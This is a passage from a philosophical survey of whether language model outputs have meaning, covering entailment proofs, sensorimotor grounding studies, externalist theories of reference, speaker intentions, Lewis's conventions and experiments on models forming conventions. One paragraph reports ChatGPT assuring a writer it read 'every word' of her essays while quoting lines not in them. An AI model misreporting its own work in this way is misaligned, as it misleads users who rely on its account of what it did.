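The usual objection to conceptual roles as a full account of meaning is that the same pattern of relations can fit more than one set of things. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the view that conceptual roles could give a model's outputs meaning, and stress that any set of sounds or marks has endlessly many possible interpretations. Mandelkern and Linzen, who are much friendlier to language models, agree that inferences aren't enough to determine reference, but think a text model should in principle be able to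 acquire the "word-to-word" connections that inferences consist of.

Some of this disagreement is only about what to call "meaning". Bender and Koller define it as a relation to something outside language, and on that definition the connections between "nephew" and "uncle" don't count, however well a model has learned them. But a person who lacked those connections wouldn't understand "nephew", so it seems wrong to say that a model with them has learned nothing about meaning. Still, someone who knows only that cinnamon is a spice from tree bark and goes well with apples is missing something important, such as how it tastes.

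### Learning what follows from what

Any theory of meaning has to cover entailment. One sentence entails another if the first can't be true unless the second is. "Mia has a beagle" entails "Mia has a dog", but not the other way round. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, entailment can be inferred from text.

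The proof uses the fact that people avoid saying what they have already said. After "Mia has a dog", hardly anyone adds "Mia has a dog". If they also avoid adding it after "Mia has a beagle", that suggests the beagle sentence already contained the information. For two sentences x and y, the test is whether

P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

A learner that has never encountered a dog could use text alone to work out which sentences entail "Mia has a dog". Suppose that, for every 1,000 writers who stop after "Mia has a dog", one repeats it. If one writer also adds "Mia has a dog" for every 1,000 who stop after "Mia has a beagle", the ratios match, so the beagle sentence entails the dog sentence. After "Mia has a pet", the dog sentence gives new information, so perhaps one writer adds it for every 20 who stop. This ratio is different, so the pet sentence does not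 entail the dog sentence.

The proof makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the model has learned the probabilities perfectly, even for sentences that almost nobody writes. The second is that writers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation by telling the truth, trying to be informative and not wasting words.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on actual language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Unlike the writers the theory assumes, real writers often summarize, explain and draw conclusions, so an entailed sentence can be more likely to follow than the theory predicts. The result supports the idea that entailment affects which sentences occur together, but contradicts the theory's account of how.

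An earlier proof, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), is less encouraging for text models. It takes up a debate about Bender and Koller's example of a learner that gets every program ever written in Java but never sees what happens when one runs. Critics pointed out that programs often contain tests, such as a line stating that square(3) equals 9. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to interpret such lines is learning from more than form. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked what a learner could do if it could check whether any two expressions had the same value in a given context.

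If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a learner can work out which expressions mean the same. But if values depend on context, as with the variable *x* in a program, then for some classes of languages no program can do this for every language in the class. English pronouns also depend on context, but the result doesn't show that English is too hard, because it concerns whole classes of possible languages, including very awkward ones.

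The two proofs are compatible because they assume different evidence. In the 2022 proof, the learner has exact probabilities for text produced by cooperative speakers, whereas in the 2021 proof it has only answers about equality. Neither proof shows that the octopus could learn to build a catapult. Entailment is a relation between sentences, so a learner could master it completely without knowing what a coconut is.

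### What text leaves out

If text conveys roles well and sensation poorly, models should do better on some features of words than on others. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this with about 4,400 English words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). They asked four models the same questions that researchers had asked thousands of people, such as how exciting a word is, or how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The questions covered seven features that weren't directly about sensation or movement, six about the senses and five about moving parts of the body.

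The researchers then compared each model's answers with those of individual people. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than two people agree with each other.

| | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, concreteness, etc. (7) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
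| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two text-only models never reached this standard on sensation or movement. That fits the cinnamon example, but these models date from 2023 or earlier, and rating a word from 1 to 9 isn't the same as knowing what it means. Xu and colleagues note that people born blind respond to colour words much as sighted people do, so language can evidently convey a good deal about colour to someone who has never seen it. Blind people have other senses to help them, though, which a text model lacks.

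Newer models are closer to people on ratings, but they still differ from people when nobody tells them which features to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into sensation and movement, feelings, social matters, and associations with other words. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people.

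The models listed too many word associations and too few feelings, and larger models weren't reliably better. Translation may explain some of the gap, because people responded to German words and the models to English ones. But the gap also appeared in a second experiment with different words and categories, which gave 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 between people. When the researchers asked models to rate words on named features, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. So the models can report that a word has to do with feelings when asked, but they mention it less often than people do when unprompted.

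Bender and Koller's argument doesn't predict this pattern, since it gives no reason to expect a model to rate accurately how a word relates to the senses. A conceptual-role theorist can explain the ratings but has to admit that words play different roles in models than in people, because people connect "justice" with feelings more readily than models do.

### What images and ratings add

A captioned photograph of a coconut links a word to something outside text. Bender and Koller never denied that a model could learn some meaning from data like this. The leading models of 2026 all train on images, so the strict form of the octopus argument does not apply to them.

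There is some evidence that images help. In an earlier version of their study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, compared GPT-3.5, which learned from text, with GPT-4, which also learned from images. These are their correlations with people's ratings:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the thing is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
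| How much they experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Across all 18 features, GPT-4 improved more on those more closely related to vision, with a correlation of 0.77. When the researchers used a feature unrelated to vision as the reference point, the pattern disappeared or reversed. This suggests that training on images helped, but OpenAI also made other changes between the two models and published little about the differences, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of the images.

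Other results suggest that images aren't enough. Gemini had also learned from images, but it didn't reach the human standard on any of the senses. Chlapanis and colleagues found that multimodal training didn't close the gap in their listing experiments. They also cite work by Pezzelle and colleagues, in which learning from images brought a model closer to people on concrete words but did little for abstract ones. This makes sense, because abstract ideas such as justice are hard to show in an image.

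Text can supply some of what is missing if it contains the right information about how people experience things. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Although the model accepts images, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, no better than guessing. The researchers then trained it further on people's sensory and movement ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others.

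Researchers measured whether words that people rate alike also got similar ratings from a language model. Training the model on English ratings raised the correlation with people from 0.19 to 0.72. Training it on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation for the English words to 0.58, so the improvement didn't come only from learning individual words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on questions and answers helped much less.

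Like the few known towns on the map, a couple of thousand examples helped the model place many other words, probably because it had already learned how those words relate. Before the extra training, it gave "shouter" nearly the same rating for every sense and body part. Afterwards, it gave high ratings to hearing and mouth movements, as people do, although it had still received no audio.

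## Whether a model's words refer to anything

People often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student, Luke, who knows of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a sentence he has read, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved that. Luke texts the sentence to a friend. His text is false because "Peano" in it refers to Peano, even though the only thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If the name referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs about Peano, it would refer to Gödel, and the text would be true.

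A language model might refer in the same way, even if it never learned how words connect to things. Bender and Koller's octopus argument was about learning, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Names with a history

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Its best-known defenders are the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In Kripke's account, people give someone a name, for example by baptising a baby. Others learn the name from them and pass it on, in a chain that eventually reaches Luke. When Luke says "Peano", he refers to Peano because the chain began with Peano.

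Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H₂O here and XYZ there. Putnam also noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they are wrong, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches, even though they rely on experts to know which trees those are.

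If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the sentence Luke sent, their trail wouldn't be about Peano, because nothing would connect it to him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like Luke's text or the ants' trail. A text model receives only form, but that form comes from people who were using "Peano" to talk about Peano. If the word's history is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, it may be enough for a model too, and neither needs access to that history.

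They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to the community that uses the word. Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the world is a text screen. He learns to write "Get me out of here!" and sentences about Peano, and most people would say that he refers to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and that may be why people count him as a member of the community.

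### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs are meaningless because a speaker's intentions are needed to fix what words mean on a particular occasion, and models lack intentions of the right kind.

Their main example is "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita sees something in the window, takes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she did not say something true. If that's right, Sita's intention determined what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. It would also be odd for Sita to say the sentence if she knew only that the thing was one kind of bat or the other.

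The sentence "There is something in the boot" raises the same problem for whole dialects. A boot is footwear in Canada but can also be the luggage space of a car in Britain, so Sita's intention has to settle which convention she is following. Even if she intends to follow the British one, she can't use the sentence in Toronto to talk about a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand.

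Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. Any set of marks fits infinitely many possible languages, so without attitudes that tie the marks to one of them, even an unambiguous word would mean nothing. The attitudes don't have to be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and it's enough that one of these concepts leads her to speak.

They give several reasons for denying that models have anything similar:

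- Tokens are often fragments with no meaning of their own.
- "Bat" gets the same vector (list of numbers) whichever kind of bat it stands for.
- A Transformer can be trained on proteins or brain scans as well as text, and has no way of knowing which it is processing.
- Training rewards only correct predictions of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has are about tokens.

The claim about vectors is true only at the first step. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a Transformer's layers replace each word's initial vector with one that depends on the surrounding text. "Bat" in an answer about flying mammals therefore has different activations from "bat" in an answer about cricket. This difference isn't an intention, but it does mean that something in the model can distinguish the two meanings. The point about proteins isn't convincing either,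 because what matters is how the whole system is connected. Nothing in a single nerve cell in Sita's brain shows whether its signals began as light or sound.

The argument is stronger when applied to a sentence without context. If a model produces only "A bat is stuck in the window", the network may contain nothing that favours either meaning of "bat". This is a reason to call that output ambiguous, but it doesn't show that every output is meaningless.

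### Napoleon the aardvark

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an example from Kripke to argue that a word's history can't fix its reference without the speaker's intentions, as externalists might claim it can. Someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name reached them through a chain of speakers going back to the emperor, but when they call the aardvark they aren't talking about the emperor. Kripke concluded that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. So a model that can't intend to defer to other speakers can't inherit what their words refer to.

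Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection. They reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke's case refutes it. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as the community does. Small children seem to have this intention, and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such a general intention wouldn't determine which kind of bat a speaker refers to.

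The aardvark example shows that a speaker can break a chain by starting a new use of a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the stronger claim that every speaker who continues the old use must intend to do so. That doesn't follow, because continuing could be the default. Grindrod points out that Kripke included this requirement to deal with reused names.

### Real meaning or pretence?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a chatbot's answers seem to mean something because readers supply what they call *ersatz* meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that a bat can, you take "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. You can learn something true this way even though, on their view, there is no fact about what "bat" meant.

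The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald compare models to a photocopier, whose copies of a book have meaning although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but only because they preserve what the author wrote, whereas a model produces new sentences. They add that if English had kept its grammar and word statistics but its words had entirely different meanings, a model would have learned the same weights. This is a problem for the view that the network itself is sensitive to meaning, but an externalist would expect it, because people on Earth and Twin Earth could have the same beliefs about "water" and still refer to different liquids.

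Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, object that even criticism of chatbots depends on what their outputs mean. They describe how ChatGPT assured the writer Amanda Guinzburg in 2025 that it was reading "every word" of her essays, and quoted lines that weren't in them. To call that assurance false, you have to treat it as a claim about her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that people also call "Sherlock Holmes lived in Paris" false without thinking that Holmes was real. The objection doesn't refute them, but it shows how much ordinary talk about chatbots they have to treat as pretence.

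### Doing without the intention

Stone and Stojnić set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
2. Outputs are meaningful only if whatever produced them had communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the first. Stone and Stojnić give up the second, because they think it is false even of people. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, because related words compete during speech and the wrong one sometimes comes out. The speaker has then produced the word "bat" without intending to. On their account, which word someone has used depends on which entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary produced it, and on that entry's history. For example, the English word "racket" for sports equipment goes back to Arabic, while the separate word "racket" for noise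 began as an imitation of a sound.

This account also explains Sita's sentence about the bat without needing to appeal to her intention. She said something false because the entry for the animal produced her word. Experiments could partly settle whether a model has anything like these entries. Researchers could change the activations that distinguish the two kinds of bat and see whether the rest of the model's answer changes to match, as they did with gaps in questions.

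Grindrod starts his reply by separating the question of how a mental state can be about something from the question of how words can. He doubts that a model trained only to predict text has mental states about the world, but he thinks the second question is the relevant one, because it covers what ordinary speakers do when they use a language that already exists. Founding a convention may take intentions, but once it exists, someone can follow it without having those intentions every time.

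Grindrod applies two theories of this kind. In the first, the British philosopher Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with the thing directly and can add information about it, and consumers, who rely on what producers pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod thinks models are consumers of every name they use. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, so Grindrod has to drop that requirement.

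The other theory is Millikan's, in which a word has its meaning because people keep reproducing it for a purpose it has served before. The ants' trail isn't part of that history. Grindrod also excludes a simple program that looks only at the previous word, since its statistics are too shallow to reflect why people use a word where they do. He argues that a large model's statistics do reflect this, so the word's purpose helps explain why the model produces it. This distinction is plausible, but it makes meaningful use a matter of degree, because models range from such simple programs to the largest networks.

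Grindrod concedes that words like "that" and "tall" remain a problem. If Sita calls a five-year-old "quite tall", she means tall for his age, and many philosophers would say that her intention sets that standard. The usual alternative explanations appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what is in view, and a text model has little or no access to these.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue for externalism about AI systems in general. They describe SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rejects a woman's mortgage application by giving her a score of 550. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the system's history and its relations to the world, since she can't find it by inspecting the calculations. They think philosophers' theories of meaning include human features that a more general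 theory could do without. They propose that a system can use a name to refer to the dominant source of the information it received in training.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. On this principle, if the boxer Muhammad Ali dominates the training text, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to the principle as it stands, but an obvious repair is to also count information from the conversation, where the chatbot got this customer's name.

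In a later book, which Stone and Stojnić discuss, Cappelen and Dever go further and reject the puzzle's third claim, holding that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that the more modest externalist view also has a gap, because externalists haven't fully explained what reference is if it is neither direct acquaintance with a thing nor a bare causal chain.

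### Do readers supply the meaning?

For the later Wittgenstein, words have meaning through their use in shared activities, and following a rule requires a practice in which others can correct you. Fenoglio (2026) applies this view to chatbots in *Asymmetric Communication*. When a person and a model exchange messages, only the person judges whether an answer is correct, only people are accountable for acting on it, and the answer has no standing until someone takes it up. A better model would be more persuasive, but its role in the exchange would be the same. According to Fenoglio, nothing a model does could show otherwise, because taking part in such a practice means that others can challenge and sanction you, which isn't a skill that a test could detect.

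This is a sensible account of responsibility. If a doctor relies on a chatbot's wrong answer, we blame the doctor or the company, and punishing the network would be pointless. It works less well as an account of reference, because a letter lost in the post has no standing with anyone but is still about the people it mentions. Stone and Stojnić also warn that if readers supply all the meaning of a chatbot's words, it is hard to see why the same wouldn't be true of human speech.

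### Lewis's six conditions

Lewis's conditions are a more exact test of whether a chatbot is party to the conventions of English. They apply to the regularity of being truthful and trusting in English.

| Condition | Does a chatbot meet it? | Does it turn on beliefs or reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It conforms | Its answers are often true, and it usually goes along with what users tell it. But being truthful means saying only what you believe, and trusting means believing others | Yes |
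| 2. It believes that others conform | Its predictions fit a world where people mostly write what they think is true. Whether that counts as a belief is disputed | Yes |
| 3. That belief gives it a reason to conform | Training causes it to conform, but a cause isn't always a reason | Yes |
| 4. It prefers everyone to conform | Only if it has preferences | Yes, on preferences |
| 5. Another regularity would have worked as well | The same network could have learned Japanese instead. But the alternative also has to meet conditions 3 and 4 | Indirectly |
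| 6. All this is mutual knowledge | It can describe the convention when asked. Lewis requires only that members have reason to believe these things, but that still assumes a believer | Yes |

The first row is the surprising one because Lewis defines conforming to a language in terms of belief, whereas a self-driving car can conform to the rule about keeping left without believing anything. Chatbots therefore fail at the first step if they have no beliefs, and anyone who thinks they do have beliefs still has to show that those beliefs give them reasons.

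A chatbot that fails these conditions can still produce meaningful sentences. On Lewis's account, the conventions of English speakers give "Madrid is the capital of Spain" its meaning in English, whoever or whatever produces the sentence. This applies equally to the ants' trail, so a follower of Lewis needs something more to distinguish chatbots from ants, such as Kripke's chains or Millikan's history of reproduction.

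### Populations of models

Using an old convention is easier than forming a new one, because a model can copy the old one from its training text. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of models could agree on a name. Each group had 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, the software paired two copies at random and asked each to choose one of the same ten letters as a name, with the letters listed in a random order. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group.

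Two copies choosing at random would match 10% of the time. With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round, but the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

The copies didn't need to reason about one another to do this. In one test with only two letters, a copy of Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A simple mathematical model without beliefs reproduced the groups' overall behaviour. Like the urns in Skyrms's version of the signalling game, these groups are evidence that a convention can arise without the attitudes in Lewis's conditions 2, 3 and 6, though they don't show whether the models have those attitudes.

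Some letters were more likely to win than others, although the payoffs were the same for every letter. When the whole alphabet was available, groups always chose A, because individual copies already preferred it. In other cases, copies that showed no preference on their first choice still favoured one letter as a group. With the letters Q and M, for example, small asymmetries in how copies responded to their history pushed groups towards M.

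Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure. In that case the weaker letter doesn't look like a real alternative in the sense of condition 5, because a convention of using it couldn't last, and so the agreement on M is less arbitrary than it would seem from the payoffs.

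Fenoglio doesn't count these regularities as norms, because the copies don't hold each other to any standard and people still judge the patterns' value. He is right about norms in his sense, but conventions as Lewis and Millikan define them don't require enforcement. The results fit Millikan's definition well, since each copy repeats a letter largely because of precedent.

### People and models together

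In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used a game closer to conversation. Two partners saw the same ten tangrams, ambiguous human figures made of simple geometric shapes. One described a figure and the other picked it out. They swapped roles every turn for 50 turns, so each figure came up five times. After each turn, both learned whether the choice was right. The pairs were two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one person and one copy of GPT-5. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had, and 109 of them completed the first experiment.

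| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Word overlap with the last description of the same figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, rising to 93% | 20, falling to 6 | 0.23, rising to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, rising to 99% | 58, falling to 56 | About twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54%, rising to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23, rising to 0.30 |

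(The overlap is the number of words the two descriptions share, divided by the number of different words in both together.)

People mostly described the figures by what they resembled, such as "the ice skater", and shortened these descriptions as they went on. The copies of GPT-5 described triangles and angles at length, and then repeated those descriptions. Both methods worked. The mixed pairs ended well below where pairs of people had started, but they did improve, so the phrase "not with each other" in the paper's full title is slightly too strong.

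In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them over time. Mixed pairs then used about as few words as pairs of people, and their accuracy improved a little, but both accuracy and overlap were still far below those of two people. But two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well on all three measures. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting a figure before they can build on each other's descriptions.

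That seems likely, but two copies of one network are much more alike than two people are. Pairs of different models would better test whether models in general form conventions with each other. The result also depends on the task. In a similar game with pictures of baskets, in which one partner gave all the descriptions, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that two models failed to form conventions and became less accurate over time.

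The tangram game also makes Grindrod's claim that models are only ever consumers of names look out of date. GPT-5 could see the figures, and when it introduces a phrase for one of them and its partner picks the right figure, the phrase has a use that no earlier speaker gave it. This is closer to what Evans calls a producer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still call the meaning ersatz, but when two copies agree on the figure 99% of the time, it is harder to maintain that there is no fact about which figure the phrase refers to.

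### If only speakers refer

All of this assumes that words can refer, which Chomsky denies. He thinks that people use words to refer, and that there is no further relation between words and things for linguists to study. One of his examples is "London", which people use for a place, its buildings or its inhabitants. They could even say that London had been destroyed and rebuilt somewhere else. No single object fits all of these uses, so the speaker, rather than the word, picks something out on each occasion.

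On this view, neither a model's words nor a person's refer to anything. Externalism can't show otherwise, because its chains of reference run through a community's shared language, and Chomsky thinks such languages explain nothing. Grindrod notes that if externalism is right, some facts about language can't be found by studying one person's mind, which is where Chomsky thinks linguists should look.

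Chomsky's view also rules out one argument against models. Critics who call a model a "stochastic parrot" think it strings words together without meaning. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), that criticism works only if meaning depends on reference to the outside world. Someone who denies that words refer can't object that a model's words don't, but can still object, as Chomsky does, that the model lacks the inner concepts and grammar that give human speech its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set his view aside because it seems to block every reply to their argument.

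Other philosophers who locate meaning inside the speaker hold that a word's role in reasoning is enough to give it meaning. A model that always infers "it's raining" from "it's raining and it's cold" would then mean *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, with "on" and "off" in place of true and false. The pattern counts as *and* only if the things it connects are already claims about something.

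For someone who shares Chomsky's view of reference but not his view of models, the question is whether the model itself can refer. Mandelkern and Linzen set that question aside, and the history of the word "Peano" wouldn't answer it. The tangram game is better evidence, because GPT-5 had to pick out one figure and get its partner to find it. Whether that counts as referring depends on whether GPT-5 was trying to direct its partner to that figure or only producing text that tends to have that effect. This is again a dispute about intentions, but it concerns what the model does rather than what its words mean.
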